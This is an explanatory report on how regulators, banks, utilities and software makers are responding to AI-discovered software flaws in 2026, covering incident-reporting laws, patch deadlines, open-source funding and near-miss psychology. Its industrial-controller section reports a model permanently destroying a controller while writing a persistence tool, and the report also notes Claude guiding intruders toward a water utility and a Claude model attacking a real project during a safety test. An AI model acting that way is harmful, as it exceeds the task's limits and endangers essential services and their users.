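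In the US, several federal agencies supervise banks. They apply general standards for safety and security, and banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. As of late May, the agencies had set no formal expectations about AI's effect on cyber risk, Pape reported. President Trump's executive order of 2 June didn't give banks a deadline for patching.

| | EU | UK | US |
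|---|---|---|---|
| Main binding duty | Detailed rules for managing technology risk (DORA) | Keep important services within limits on disruption | General security standards, incident reports within 36 hours |
| Message to banks about AI and flaws | ECB's call for faster fixes | Joint statement and non-binding practices | No formal expectations as of late May |
| Shared technology suppliers | Direct oversight of suppliers that EU authorities designate as critical | Similar powers, which the Bank wanted to see in operation in July | Regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks |

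The third row may turn out to be the most important, because a bank can't patch a program it doesn't control, however strict its own rules are. In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical to finance under DORA. Such a list helps with the biggest suppliers, but it might not include the small company in the earlier example, whose program 30 banks use to exchange payment files.

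### Do banks object, and have they become faster?

UK regulators have added hardly any new duties, so banks have had little to object to formally. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in November that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like, and that "our response shouldn't always be more rules". In July the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), warned its members that they could have less time for repairs and face more risk of disruption.

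The stronger complaint is about suppliers. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December that European authorities faced calls to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The complaint is fair, because even a bank that installs every patch within an hour is exposed until the supplier releases it, but it doesn't excuse a bank that leaves an available patch uninstalled for weeks.

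Good evidence that banks now patch faster is harder to find. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. In the same survey, 64% said AI had increased their managers' attention to patching and managing flaws more than to any other area. This may be the closest thing to evidence of a response, but it doesn't show that banks patch faster, since a bank's board could discuss patching every week and the bank could still take a month to install an update.

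Incident counts are also inconclusive. UK financial firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026, about 13 (52%) more than in May 2025, the previous peak of the past 18 months. Some of the increase may reflect the PHP emergency or more careful reporting, and the total doesn't show how many attacks involved AI or an unpatched flaw. A bank that patches faster could report more incidents for a while if hurried updates cause outages or better monitoring reveals break-ins it used to miss.

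Supervisors could directly measure how long banks take to install a patch on their most exposed systems after its release. They could collect this figure in the same way every year without writing a new rule. They will also have a chance to see how well banks recover. The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and is preparing a separate exercise on how authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

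## What is asked of software makers and other essential services?

Much of the advice to banks assumes that an owner can install a patch within days. Water companies, power stations, hospitals and railways often can't, because some of their software runs machines that have to be stopped for an update. They depend heavily on manufacturers to fix flaws and warn customers about them. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

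### Computers that run machines

A water treatment plant typically relies on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, sturdy computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. A controller may stay in service for 20 years or more. The designers of older models often assumed that only people inside the plant could reach the controllers, so some models accept commands without a password. Many owners have since connected their controllers to the office network or the internet so that an engineer can check a pump from home.

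Installing an update usually means stopping the equipment, and few plants have duplicate equipment on which to test the update first. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average, even when staff install every patch at the first opportunity. Stopping every three months would cut the average wait to six weeks, but Mythos Preview built its first exploit from a Firefox patch in under an hour.

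Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and infusion pumps, because the manufacturer usually has to approve any update that could affect how the device treats a patient. Ordinary hospital computers can also stay unpatched for too long. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led hospitals in England to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, although Microsoft had already released a patch. A small town's water utility may not have a security specialist to read the warning.

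A water company can't undo an overdose of chlorine after people have drunk the water, the way a bank can correct a wrong balance from its records. Engineers plan for faulty equipment, and a well-designed plant has separate safety systems, mechanical limits and staff who can run it by hand. An attacker who has taken over one programmable logic controller (PLC) would therefore still have to defeat other protections to poison a town, but might well be able to stop its water pumps.

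### A Claude model and an industrial controller

Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, tested how much an AI model could help with an attack on a controller. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one controller from the German company WAGO. They wanted to adapt it to a similar WAGO controller with the same flaw, which had been public since 2021. They gave Claude the old exploit, the second controller and its compiled software.

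Claude crashed the second controller but struggled to take control of it. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was in the code, helped it reconstruct parts of the program and steered it away from false leads. Claude then worked out why the attack kept failing and ran its own commands on the controller without a password. This last stage took eight and a half hours over several days and cost $535.74 in model use. Once it had control, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

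The researchers next asked for a program that would let an attacker keep controlling the device remotely. While testing one version, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently destroyed the controller. A spy who wanted to stay hidden would consider that a failure, but an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump might not. Forescout thinks the more immediate danger is that an agent with permission to work on such equipment will damage it by mistake.

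The test started from a known flaw and a working exploit, and an expert helped throughout, so it doesn't show that a beginner could attack a waterworks. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The target was a single controller, and nobody tried to change how a plant treats its water or to get past a safety system. Forescout had used the same flaw in earlier research, in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, but that work took a lot of expertise.

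*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) has a slightly misleading headline, because Opus 4.6 was no longer among the strongest models when the article appeared on 1 September. Mythos Preview had already proved far better at building exploits, so a newer model would probably need less help with a controller. Even Sonnet 4.6, while looking for the known flaw, pointed to what may be a separate, unreported one.

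Attackers often have easier ways in. Forescout notes that recent attacks disrupted US water and wastewater plants through internet-exposed controllers, without any sophisticated exploit. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes a January 2026 attack on a utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The unidentified attackers were also targeting several Mexican government organisations. They used AI tools extensively, and Claude pointed them towards the utility's industrial systems. For now, most utilities would gain more from taking their controllers off the internet than from preparing for AI-built exploits.

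### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products that contain software, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. It applies to any manufacturer that sells them in the EU, wherever the company is based. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in at the servers that send out its updates.

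The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its products, and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller one.

Companies have only a day to send the first warning, but it needs to include little more than the product, its version, a summary and the time the company found out. Details of the flaw and the exploit become compulsory only at 72 hours, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

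The manufacturer files each report once, on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team, normally in the country where the company has its main EU office. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and ENISA usually gets a copy at the same time.

The reporting duties took effect on time, on 11 September. The Commission was still testing the reporting website at the end of July, but Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA launched it the day the duties began. The first version was only in English, and companies had to type every report into a web form. ENISA released an upgrade on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Companies can't yet use the site to report near misses voluntarily, although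 such reports would let others learn from an attack before it did any harm.

A manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has attacked. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects therefore wouldn't qualify, however serious. The reporting deadline also starts running only when the manufacturer learns of an attack, so a company that never looks for attacks has less to report.

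The Act's broader duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates for as long as customers can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. This should help buyers of new controllers but does little for controllers already installed. It also doesn't cover hospital scanners, because medical devices come under separate EU rules.

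### Could the reporting website become a target?

Spies and criminals would want a collection of unpatched flaws that work in real attacks. While the EU was negotiating the law in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that such a collection would tempt attackers and that governments could use the reports for their own spying. In the example above, the site could hold a description of the flaw for 57 days before customers had a patch.

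Part of the official reply is in the law's preamble, reproduced by Prighter, which tells ENISA to design the platform so that reports stay confidential, especially when no security update exists. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the platform has security measures to protect confidentiality, and that national teams may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. Markovic explains that ENISA then sees only part of the information at first.

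Delays reduce the number of offices that hold a copy, but the first national team still has to receive the full report, and a promise of confidentiality won't protect it if security is weak. The narrow scope of the duty is more reassuring, because at least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw on the site. A theft would tell more people about these flaws, but it would seldom expose one that no attacker knew about. AI companies' own files may be a more valuable target. Anthropic alone has details of thousands of flaws with no known patch, and attackers may not know about most of them.

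### Duties on the operators

Three sets of rules cover the organisations that run essential services or government systems.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main time limits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport | Incident warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force through national laws |
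| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, data centres, companies that run other firms' IT | The same | Not yet law in early December |
| US: CISA's directive 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws | In force, with full adoption due by 7 December |

NIS2 requires operators to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible for approving the measures. It sets no general deadline for patches, which makes sense for a plant that can stop only once a year. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country has to put it into its own laws. The deadline for doing so was 17 October 2024, but most governments missed it, and in May 2025 the Commission was still formally warning 19 of the 27 member states. NIS2 generally leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees, so many small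 water utilities have no duties under it.

The UK bill would update 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, water and health. Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, says it would bring British rules closer to NIS2. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), operators would also have to report significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately disrupting the service. Regulators would then hear about some near misses, while the EU's website can't yet accept reports of them. Technology suppliers would have to tell affected customers about incidents, so a hospital could learn of a break-in at the company that runs its computers.

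The government has added to the bill. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers restrict risky suppliers. Another amendment, from 19 October, is meant to help the government find out how security incidents involving AI happen, but further legislation and consultation must follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

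A House of Lords committee thinks the bill is too narrow. It called the government complacent and urged it to regulate more organisations (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill leaves out most of the public sector, although a senior government security official told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

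The bill is also moving slowly. In January its supporters expected it to become law by the middle of 2026, but the Commons was still considering the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. Compliancehub.wiki doesn't expect it to have much practical effect until about 2028, because ministers will still have to write the detailed regulations after it passes. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, those regulations will have to deal with much stronger models than the ones Parliament has been debating.

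The US has the strictest patch deadline, but it applies to the fewest organisations. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA shortened the limit partly because attackers use AI. Federal agencies have three calendar days to repair the most dangerous flaws, switch off the affected system or take it off the internet. Other flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA set a three-day deadline for the PHP flaws in October. CISA set the same deadline for MONAI Label in November.

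"Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Butera told AFCEA, a military communications association. CISA encourages states, cities and private operators to follow the same rules but can't require it. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states check the cybersecurity of water utilities, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Electricity is regulated more strictly, with binding standards that require large grid operators to check for new patches at least every 35 days.

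The federal deadline can still affect private companies through their contracts. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their agreements with them, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Rosanes (2026) suggests in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that insurers may also start to use three days as a benchmark.

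Many plants couldn't safely patch every controller within three days if an insurer expected it. The federal rule is more sensible because it lets an agency meet the deadline by disconnecting a system, and leave low-risk flaws until the next upgrade. A water company could similarly disconnect a controller from the internet on the first day and patch it at the next planned shutdown.

### Who pays for the open-source code?

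Manufacturers build open-source code into their products, and operators use it directly. Neither has to pay for it, so a program that thousands of hospitals depend on can have one unpaid maintainer. AI has made this arrangement harder to defend, because companies profit from selling the models while volunteers deal with the resulting reports of security flaws.

Those companies have begun to contribute, for example through Anthropic's $35 million fund and OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Such help can arrive within weeks, and it seems fair that the companies behind so many reports should help to deal with them. But even if Anthropic spent its whole fund on salaries, at $150,000 per developer it would pay for only about 230 developers for one year. That is one for every three of the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November. A company can also stop giving when its own business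 slows, and free model use tends to turn up more flaws without adding anyone to fix them.

Governments can pay for longer, and they have good reason to, because everybody benefits from safer public code but each user would prefer somebody else to pay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, paid for the 2024 audit of PHP that led to the first sign of PHP2Shell. The repair then stalled, partly for lack of resources. An audit can therefore leave users no safer if there is no money for repairs. With public funding, taxpayers also subsidise software companies that could afford to pay, and a new budget can end the funding.

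Legal liability would make companies pay for the harm their insecure products cause. The main benefit is that a company using a neglected component in its product would have a reason to maintain it or pay somebody who will. But volunteers might stop publishing code if users could sue them. Lawsuits are also slow, and a victim may struggle to prove which of several flaws let the attacker in.

The EU has tried to avoid the first problem. Its Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such code into a product it sells is responsible for that product. Only individuals can claim, for example for an injury or damaged property, so a water company can't claim for money it loses in an attack. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience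 Act will require manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. This could save maintainers more work than a small grant would.

The UK is at an earlier stage. Its National Cyber Action Plan of 9 December promises a consultation on whether liability for cyber incidents "should sit differently across the economy", according to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*.

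Making commercial sellers liable seems the best of these options for code inside a product, because the seller earns money from the product and can include the cost of maintenance in its price. Liability doesn't help a hospital or water company that downloads a free program and runs it directly, since there is no seller to hold liable. Public money is probably the only steady way to pay for maintaining that code.

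## Does the alarm fit the harm?

The damage that investigators have traced to AI-found flaws in 2026 is small compared with the response. Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes the BBC's technology editor, who had "never seen such a dramatic, public and global response" to a cyber event that hadn't happened yet. Six weeks after the PHP patches, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". This is hard to answer because a prevented disaster looks the same afterwards as a false alarm.

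### The year 2000 problem

Many 20th-century programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. A pension program might calculate a negative age for a man born in 1930. Organisations searched their code for years, at a cost of more than $100 billion in the US and more than $250 billion worldwide, according to Scientific American. The date then passed with few serious failures. According to TIME, people were relieved at first, then derided the whole thing as a hoax.

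One way to settle the argument is to compare countries that prepared with countries that didn't. South Korea and Russia did little and avoided serious trouble, as did many small businesses. The Conversation answers that they benefited from other people's work, because software makers sent patches worldwide. Newsday adds that many countries relied less on computers than the United States did. These replies explain how unprepared countries could have escaped a real danger, but they don't prove there was one.

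Better evidence comes from before 2000, when engineers could set a test system's clock forward and see what broke. The Conversation concludes from these tests and from code reviews that the damage would have been much worse without the repairs. Some failures still happened. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

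Retrospectives usually credit programmers for how little went wrong in Y2K, according to the encyclopedia article *Year 2000 problem*, but Newser notes that experts still disagree about the reason. A practitioner quoted in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* guessed that 70% of the concern was unfounded, "but you had to do the research anyway". Some wasted effort does seem to have been unavoidable, since nobody could have known in advance which concerns were justified.

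The PHP emergency allows both kinds of test. Attacking an unpatched copy of PHP is like setting the clock forward, and researchers who did this showed that the flaws were dangerous. Matt Suiche of the security company Tolmo said his team built a working exploit in less than a day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

The millions of unpatched servers are comparable to South Korea and Russia, which did relatively little to prepare for the Y2K bug. Few of these servers are known to have been broken into, which is evidence against the worst predictions. But some were behind filters from companies such as Cloudflare, so their owners also benefited from other people's work. Attackers can still target an unpatched PHP server months later, whereas computer owners could relax once the year 2000 had begun safely.

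### What people learn from a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied near misses since the 2000s. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but didn't because of luck, which is narrower than the definition security staff usually use. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argued that managers count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, people rated a manager who had made poor decisions before a spacecraft launch. The ratings were about as high when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed.

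In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested whether near misses change what people do. People who were told about an earlier near miss were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. In a second study, people decided whether to leave home before a hurricane, and near-miss information had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Newswise reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters also chose less insurance after a near miss.

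The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

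In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. A resident might hear only that an earlier storm left the house undamaged (resilient), or also hear that a tree fell where the car is usually parked (vulnerable). Dillon thinks such details change how bad people expect a disaster to be, but not how likely they think it is. Optimism may also play a part. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who read about a harmless near miss felt more optimistic, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. Their general willingness to take risks did not change.

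Most of these experiments involved imagined storms, and at least one cybersecurity experiment found the opposite effect. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) found that people who had experienced a near miss chose safer responses, at least when the researchers described the options in terms of what people could gain. False alarms don't always make people careless either. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina residents, many of whom had left home in 1996 before a hurricane that then missed them. That experience had only a minor influence on their decision whether to leave before the next one.

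A near miss can also contain good news. If a sea wall stops a flood, residents are right to trust the wall, but if the storm turns away before reaching it, they have learned nothing about it. To learn from a near miss, people need to work out which of the things that prevented harm would do so again.

### How people described the emergencies of 2026

Many statements about PHP2Shell encouraged people to think the system had worked. The PHP Foundation wrote that coordinated disclosure had worked well until the leak, and OpenAI stressed that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Politico that the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". He was reporting what the agency had seen, but people could easily conclude from his remark that the danger had been small.

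*The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) has a headline that encourages the opposite conclusion. The journalist Zack Whittaker, who admits he expected a wave of mass hacks, writes in the same list that disclosure worked and that "we got lucky" (*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, 2026).

The escape was due partly to the planned early release of patches to large web hosts, which can work again, and partly to luck in the difficulty of the exploit and the timing of the leak. An organisation that came through October unharmed has good reason to keep its arrangements for urgent patches, but not to assume that the next flaw will be as hard to use.

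The UK's AI Security Institute set a better example. When a Claude model attacked a real software project during one of its tests, the institute reported no harm but still treated the attack as a near miss and cut off internet access for such tests.

### The case that the alarm is excessive

The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of numbered flaws, so the total of 100,000 for 2026 makes the danger sound much greater than it is. Warnings about particular flaws can also be wrong. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the security community faces growing scrutiny because the attacks it had warned of were slow to arrive.

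Attackers often don't need a software flaw. In its 2025 study of breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers got in with stolen logins in 22% of cases, through a software flaw in 20% and through phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. Fraud accounted for about $13.7 billion of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024. In April 2025 attackers got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating somebody, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Faster patching would have prevented little of these losses.

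Ordinary accidents can also cause more disruption than a famous security flaw. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) lists examples of both from the same week. A power fault in one London zone of Google's cloud took down 38 services and disrupted several banks, including Lloyds and HSBC. The PHP emergency took 32 UK government services offline, mostly because officials switched them off as a precaution.

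The companies that raise the alarm often profit from it. Scribner quotes OpenAI calling the PHP discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", while the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe "arguably in software history". Both companies helped find the flaws, and both sell products or services to defenders. Ryan Austin of Calif, which also helped find the flaws, told the Guardian that exploitation didn't appear to have become widespread. His statement is more credible because it made Calif's discovery sound less important.

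Website owners may have been right to act on the warning even though most sites escaped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a shop's website for an afternoon costs £2,000, a break-in costs £200,000, and an open site has a 2% chance of a break-in. Every shop should close, because closing costs less than the £4,000 expected loss from staying open. Yet 98 of every 100 owners who closed would not have had a break-in anyway, and many of them will remember the warning as a false alarm.

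### The case that the alarm is too weak

Public counts leave out flaws that finders have not yet disclosed. In November Anthropic alone had tens of thousands of suspected flaws awaiting review, and thousands of reported ones with no known patch. Attackers may know some of these already.

Victims of cyberattacks have reasons to keep quiet, and some don't know they were attacked. The FBI counted only about $12 million in losses for 2024 from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI warns that this figure is too low, partly because it leaves out lost business and many victims never report an attack. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover couldn't hide an attack in September 2025 because its factories stopped for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. During the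 shutdown, the company still did not explain how the attackers had got in.

Confirmation can also come late. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attacks on PHP. Jones reported the first apparent success on 27 October, when the AI company Perplexity announced that an attacker had run commands on one of its honeypots. The attack did no harm because the target was a decoy, but it showed that somebody outside the research teams had a working exploit. A day later, Corvin reported 24 compromised firewalls. Anyone who had decided on 22 October that the warnings were wrong would have had to reconsider within a week.

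The old breach figures may be a poor guide to future breaches. Verizon's 2025 study covers the year to October 2024, long before Mythos Preview or the freely downloadable GLM-5.3. Even then, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose by about a third in a year. Most studies covering all of 2026 will appear in 2027. For now, the sceptics have the better evidence about how much damage AI-found flaws have done, but most of that evidence comes from a time when attackers had much weaker tools.

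### How the scares reached the public

Security flaws rarely become national news. Palmer (2026) notes with some surprise in *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* that this time the BBC ran live blogs to explain what was happening. The coverage mixed measurements with opinions, and readers could easily confuse the two.

| What the public heard about PHP2Shell | Basis | What it shows |
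|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, and millions by the next day | Cloudflare's network records | Attackers tried often, but not how often they succeeded |
| 32 UK government services offline | A count of services | Mostly precautions, not break-ins |
| No successful attack seen in three countries by 22 October | Officials' observations | Nobody there had noticed one yet |
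| Among the most severe flaws "in software history" | Wiz's opinion | How one of the finders rated the flaws |
| A flaw "affecting 70% of the internet" | A news headline | A misreading of a survey of websites |

The last line comes from Eadicicco and Ziady (2026), in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*. The 70% figure covers only websites, and the internet includes much more.

Polls measure worry, not harm, and people worried about cyberattacks long before AI could carry them out. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in 19 countries, a median of 67% called cyberattacks from other countries a major threat, so a high figure today wouldn't show that the events of 2026 had frightened anybody. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after an emergency, and ask separately about attacks that use AI. Surveys of professionals have a similar limit. UK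 financial firms that told regulators they expected AI's hacking abilities to affect them were making a forecast, not reporting losses.

Share prices measure what investors expect companies to earn. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the day of its faulty update in July 2024, when investors could see the damage and who had caused it. In February 2026, shares in several security companies fell after Anthropic introduced a tool that scans code for flaws. Investors seem to have been worried about a new competitor, because if they had mainly feared more attacks, they might have expected those companies to sell more. The fall is therefore poor evidence of how much danger the public faced.

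### What an incident report should contain

Outsiders could judge an emergency much better if the organisations involved published the same few facts each time:

- how many systems were vulnerable, and how somebody counted them
- when people found, reported and patched the flaw, and the dates of the first known attempt and the first known success
- how many attacks succeeded, separately from the number of attempts, and the evidence for each success
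- what the attackers took, changed or stopped, and for how long
- what prevented greater harm, and whether it would work again
- what AI contributed, and how investigators know
- what the response cost, including any precautionary shutdowns

The fifth item matters most for a near miss, because it separates good preparation from luck. Many PHP users could also have answered it easily. A web host could have said that it had installed the patch before the first attack reached it, and a shop owner could have said that the site was still unpatched but nobody had managed to exploit it.

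Aviation routinely collects reports of near misses. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) proposed the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for near misses with AI. NASA has run the system since 1976 on behalf of the US aviation regulator. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send NASA a confidential report, and NASA removes the names before it publishes anything. The regulator usually won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional mistake reported within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

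Cyber rules mostly cover attacks that have already caused trouble. The table compares the aviation system with the EU's NIS2 directive for essential services and a 2023 rule for US-listed companies.

| | Aviation system | NIS2 | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | The main purpose | Voluntary reports | Not required |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which has no power to punish | A national authority or response team | Investors and the public |
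| Protection for the reporter | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake | Reporting does not in itself increase liability | None in particular |
| What outsiders can read | Individual reports without names | Mostly summaries | A short statement on the incident and its effects |

Aviation's system also has limits. Because reports are voluntary, their number can't show how often near misses happen, and a rise may only mean that people are more willing to report. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of problems on unmanned NASA flights. People at NASA were less likely to report near misses when the organisation put less emphasis on safety. An organisation with few reported near misses may therefore be more dangerous than one with many.

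Unlike most aviation reports, security reports can help attackers, so a public account of how a flaw nearly let someone into a hospital should wait until other hospitals have had time to install the patch. A company may also fear that customers will sue over what it admits. The US had a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on air accident investigators, that published detailed reviews of major incidents, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The board studied only a few large cases, so it could not have collected the thousands of small near misses that make aviation's system useful.
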